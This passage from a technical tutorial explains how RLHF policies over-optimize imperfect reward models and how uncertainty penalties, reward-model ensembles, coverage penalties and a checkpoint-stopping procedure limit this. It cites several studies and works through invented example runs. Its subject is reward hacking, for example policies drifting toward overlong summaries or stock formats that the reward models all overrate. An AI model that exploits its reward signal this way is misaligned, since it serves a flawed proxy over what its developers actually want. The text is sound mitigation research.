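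### Subtracting the uncertainty

A common correction is to replace each score by a lower bound:

penalized score = r − κu

Here r is the reward score, u is the estimated standard deviation of its error, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In an earlier example, response C beat a reference response in 70 out of 100 comparisons, and response D beat it in 4 out of 5. Their fitted scores are 0.85 and 1.39, with standard errors of 0.22 and 1.12. With κ = 1, the penalized scores are 0.63 and 0.27, so C now ranks above D.

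If these were the only two candidates, D might well be the better choice. But an optimizer searches through thousands of responses that the data hardly cover, and the highest-scoring one has probably been overestimated by chance. The penalty makes the optimizer less likely to choose a response only because of such an error.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee for this rule when the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features and the weights are bounded. Their algorithm takes all the weights that are statistically compatible with the labels and finds each policy's average reward under the least favourable ones. It then picks the policy for which this worst case is best. With n comparisons, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is, with high probability, at most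 about

constant × √(d/n) × √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where x is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses minus a reference vector, and Σ is the average over comparisons of the feature difference multiplied by its own transpose. The last factor is small if the comparisons vary widely in the features that distinguish the best responses. The comparisons do not have to cover bad responses well, because the penalty discourages the policy from choosing anything unfamiliar.

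Without the penalty, no such guarantee holds. The paper gives an example with four responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted reward falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. With the penalty, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

The guarantee gives a rate of improvement but not a usable number, because its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. If rewards can reach 5, one factor in the constant is already about 150. The worst case is also hard to compute for a neural network. The paper suggests that penalties keeping the policy close to its starting point can substitute.

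The limit on the rewards matters in practice. In a later simulation with 10 or 20 responses and only 60 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues left the rewards unbounded, and subtracting the uncertainty did not prevent over-optimization. A response that has won its only comparison has an infinite best-fitting score, which no finite penalty can offset. The developer should therefore bound the scores or penalize the weights before subtracting the uncertainty.

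### Penalties based on an ensemble

For large reward models, developers usually estimate u from the disagreement among several models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model with different seeds on 46,000 prompts. The labels came from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in most experiments. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

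In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples and noisy labels, optimizing the average score from an ensemble of reward models eventually lowered the gold reward, but optimizing the lowest score or a variance-penalized score did not. All three methods ended with a higher gold reward than optimizing a single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The variance penalty seems to work as intended. With noisy labels, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the average score, but only by about 20% when it optimized the penalized score.

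Coste and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons and found that using an ensemble added to the benefit of more data. They report that validation loss did not predict which of the five reward models would be over-optimized. The model with the highest loss was not over-optimized, while others with slightly lower losses were. A developer therefore cannot use small differences in validation loss to choose a robust reward model.

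These results depend on the models making different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different seeds, and fine-tuning each five times as a reward model. Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Two models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, and each overrated the responses the other scored highest.

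Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model. Neither kind of ensemble prevented errors that all its members shared. For example, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, optimization converges to the best policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

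Another obstacle is that ensembles need extra memory and computation, even when their members are small adapters. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes this problem and looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to any trained reward model.

### Limiting how much more likely a response can become

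Huang and colleagues take a different route that needs no ensemble. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, selects among samples from a fixed policy and penalizes coverage instead of KL divergence. The best policy under such a penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × max(0, r(y) − cut-off)

where π₀ is the starting policy. A response's probability therefore grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. Under a KL penalty, it grows exponentially with the score.

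This makes a large difference for rare, badly overrated responses. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 scores 5 but has a true reward of −2, and the model scores all others correctly. Suppose the developer sets each penalty so that the correctly scored responses average 1.25. With a KL penalty, the policy gives the bad response 19% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.62. With a coverage penalty, it gives the bad response 1.2% of the time, and its average true reward is 1.21.

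Huang and colleagues prove that their method does not get worse as N grows, because the penalty, rather than the number of samples, determines how far the policy moves. They confirmed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy levelled off. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty raises the cut-off, and at a cut-off of 2 the bad response in the example would appear 26% of the time.

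### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The penalty is too weak to keep the policy from choosing responses that won by luck if u is too small, and it makes the policy reject good responses with enough supporting data if u is too large. The next table shows both effects with κ = 1. It adds a response E, which beat the reference in 18 of 20 comparisons and so is very probably better than C.

| Response | Record | Score | Standard error | Penalized, u half the right size | Penalized, u correct | Penalized, u three times too large |
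|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| D | 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 0.83 | 0.27 | −1.97 |
| E | 18 of 20 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 1.82 | 1.45 | −0.04 |

When u is half the right size, D still ranks above C, so the penalty achieves nothing. When u is three times the right size, C ranks above E, even though E's record is much better.

An error estimate could realistically be half the right size, because the shortcut in *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian layer can shrink its standard deviations by at least half. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds can also understate the error, because all of them learned from the same labels. Leaving each member's arbitrary offset in place can overstate it.

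Training set size can also change the strength of a variance penalty. Doubling all of a reward model's scores doubles its standard deviations but quadruples its variances, so a penalty equal to a fixed multiple of the variance becomes twice as strong relative to the scores. If the one-pass models in the invented size sweep differed only in scale, the same variance penalty would be 1.74 times as strong after 32,000 comparisons as after 2,000. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem.

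*RewardUQ* tests whether upper and lower bounds on the preference probabilities are right, and finds average errors below 0.01 for the two models it examines in detail. But the test counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so bounds that are far too wide get a perfect score. The test can therefore reveal a penalty that is too weak but not one that is too strong. The study did not optimize any policies against its reward models.

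A developer can use held-out comparisons to check whether the variances are too small or too large. Under the earlier formula for a Bayesian layer, the predicted probability of a preference is σ(gap/√(1 + πv/8)), where v is the variance of the gap. The developer replaces v with m × v and finds the m that gives the lowest log-loss. The variances are too small if this m is above 1 and too large if it is below 1. The developer has to fit a common scale for the gaps at the same time, because that scale also affects how confident the predictions are. Even a good fit holds only for responses like those in the test. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less and less about a policy's responses during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

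### A stopping procedure

No formula gives the right stopping point for a particular reward model, so the developer has to measure it:

1. Set aside a judge, a reward model trained on separate comparisons and, if possible, built on a different pretrained model.
2. Rescale the training reward models on held-out comparisons and remove their offsets. If they form an ensemble, subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score.
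3. Set an outer limit. For best-of-N, a KL budget of ln(1 + 2M) is a generous one, since it assumes full overlap between prompts. Reinforcement learning uses KL divergence less efficiently, so its limit has to come from earlier runs of the same kind.
4. Optimize with a small KL penalty and save copies of the policy at evenly spaced values of √KL.
5. Score every copy with the judge on new prompts, and discard copies well past the point where its score stops rising.
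6. Have people compare the responses of the remaining copies with those of the starting policy.
7. Keep the copy with the lowest KL divergence whose win rate is not clearly below the best.
8. Read a sample of its responses, looking for changes in length, format and tone that the reward models might all overrate.

The following run is invented. People made 400 comparisons for each of three copies.

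| KL divergence | Training score | Judge's score | Win rate against starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 66% |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 16 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 64% |
| 25 | 3.5 | 0.8 | |

The training score rises throughout, so it gives no reason to stop. The judge's score is highest for the copy at a KL divergence of 9. People also prefer that copy most often, but its four-point lead over the copy at a KL divergence of 4 is only 1.2 standard errors. The developer should keep the copy at 4 or pay for more labels. Detecting a real four-point difference with 80% probability would take about 2,100 comparisons per copy.

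To go further, the developer would next collect comparisons of the chosen policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat the procedure. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total distance in k such rounds instead of one would raise the final gold reward by γ√KL × ln k. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and γ stay the same in every round and that the distances, measured as √KL, add up.
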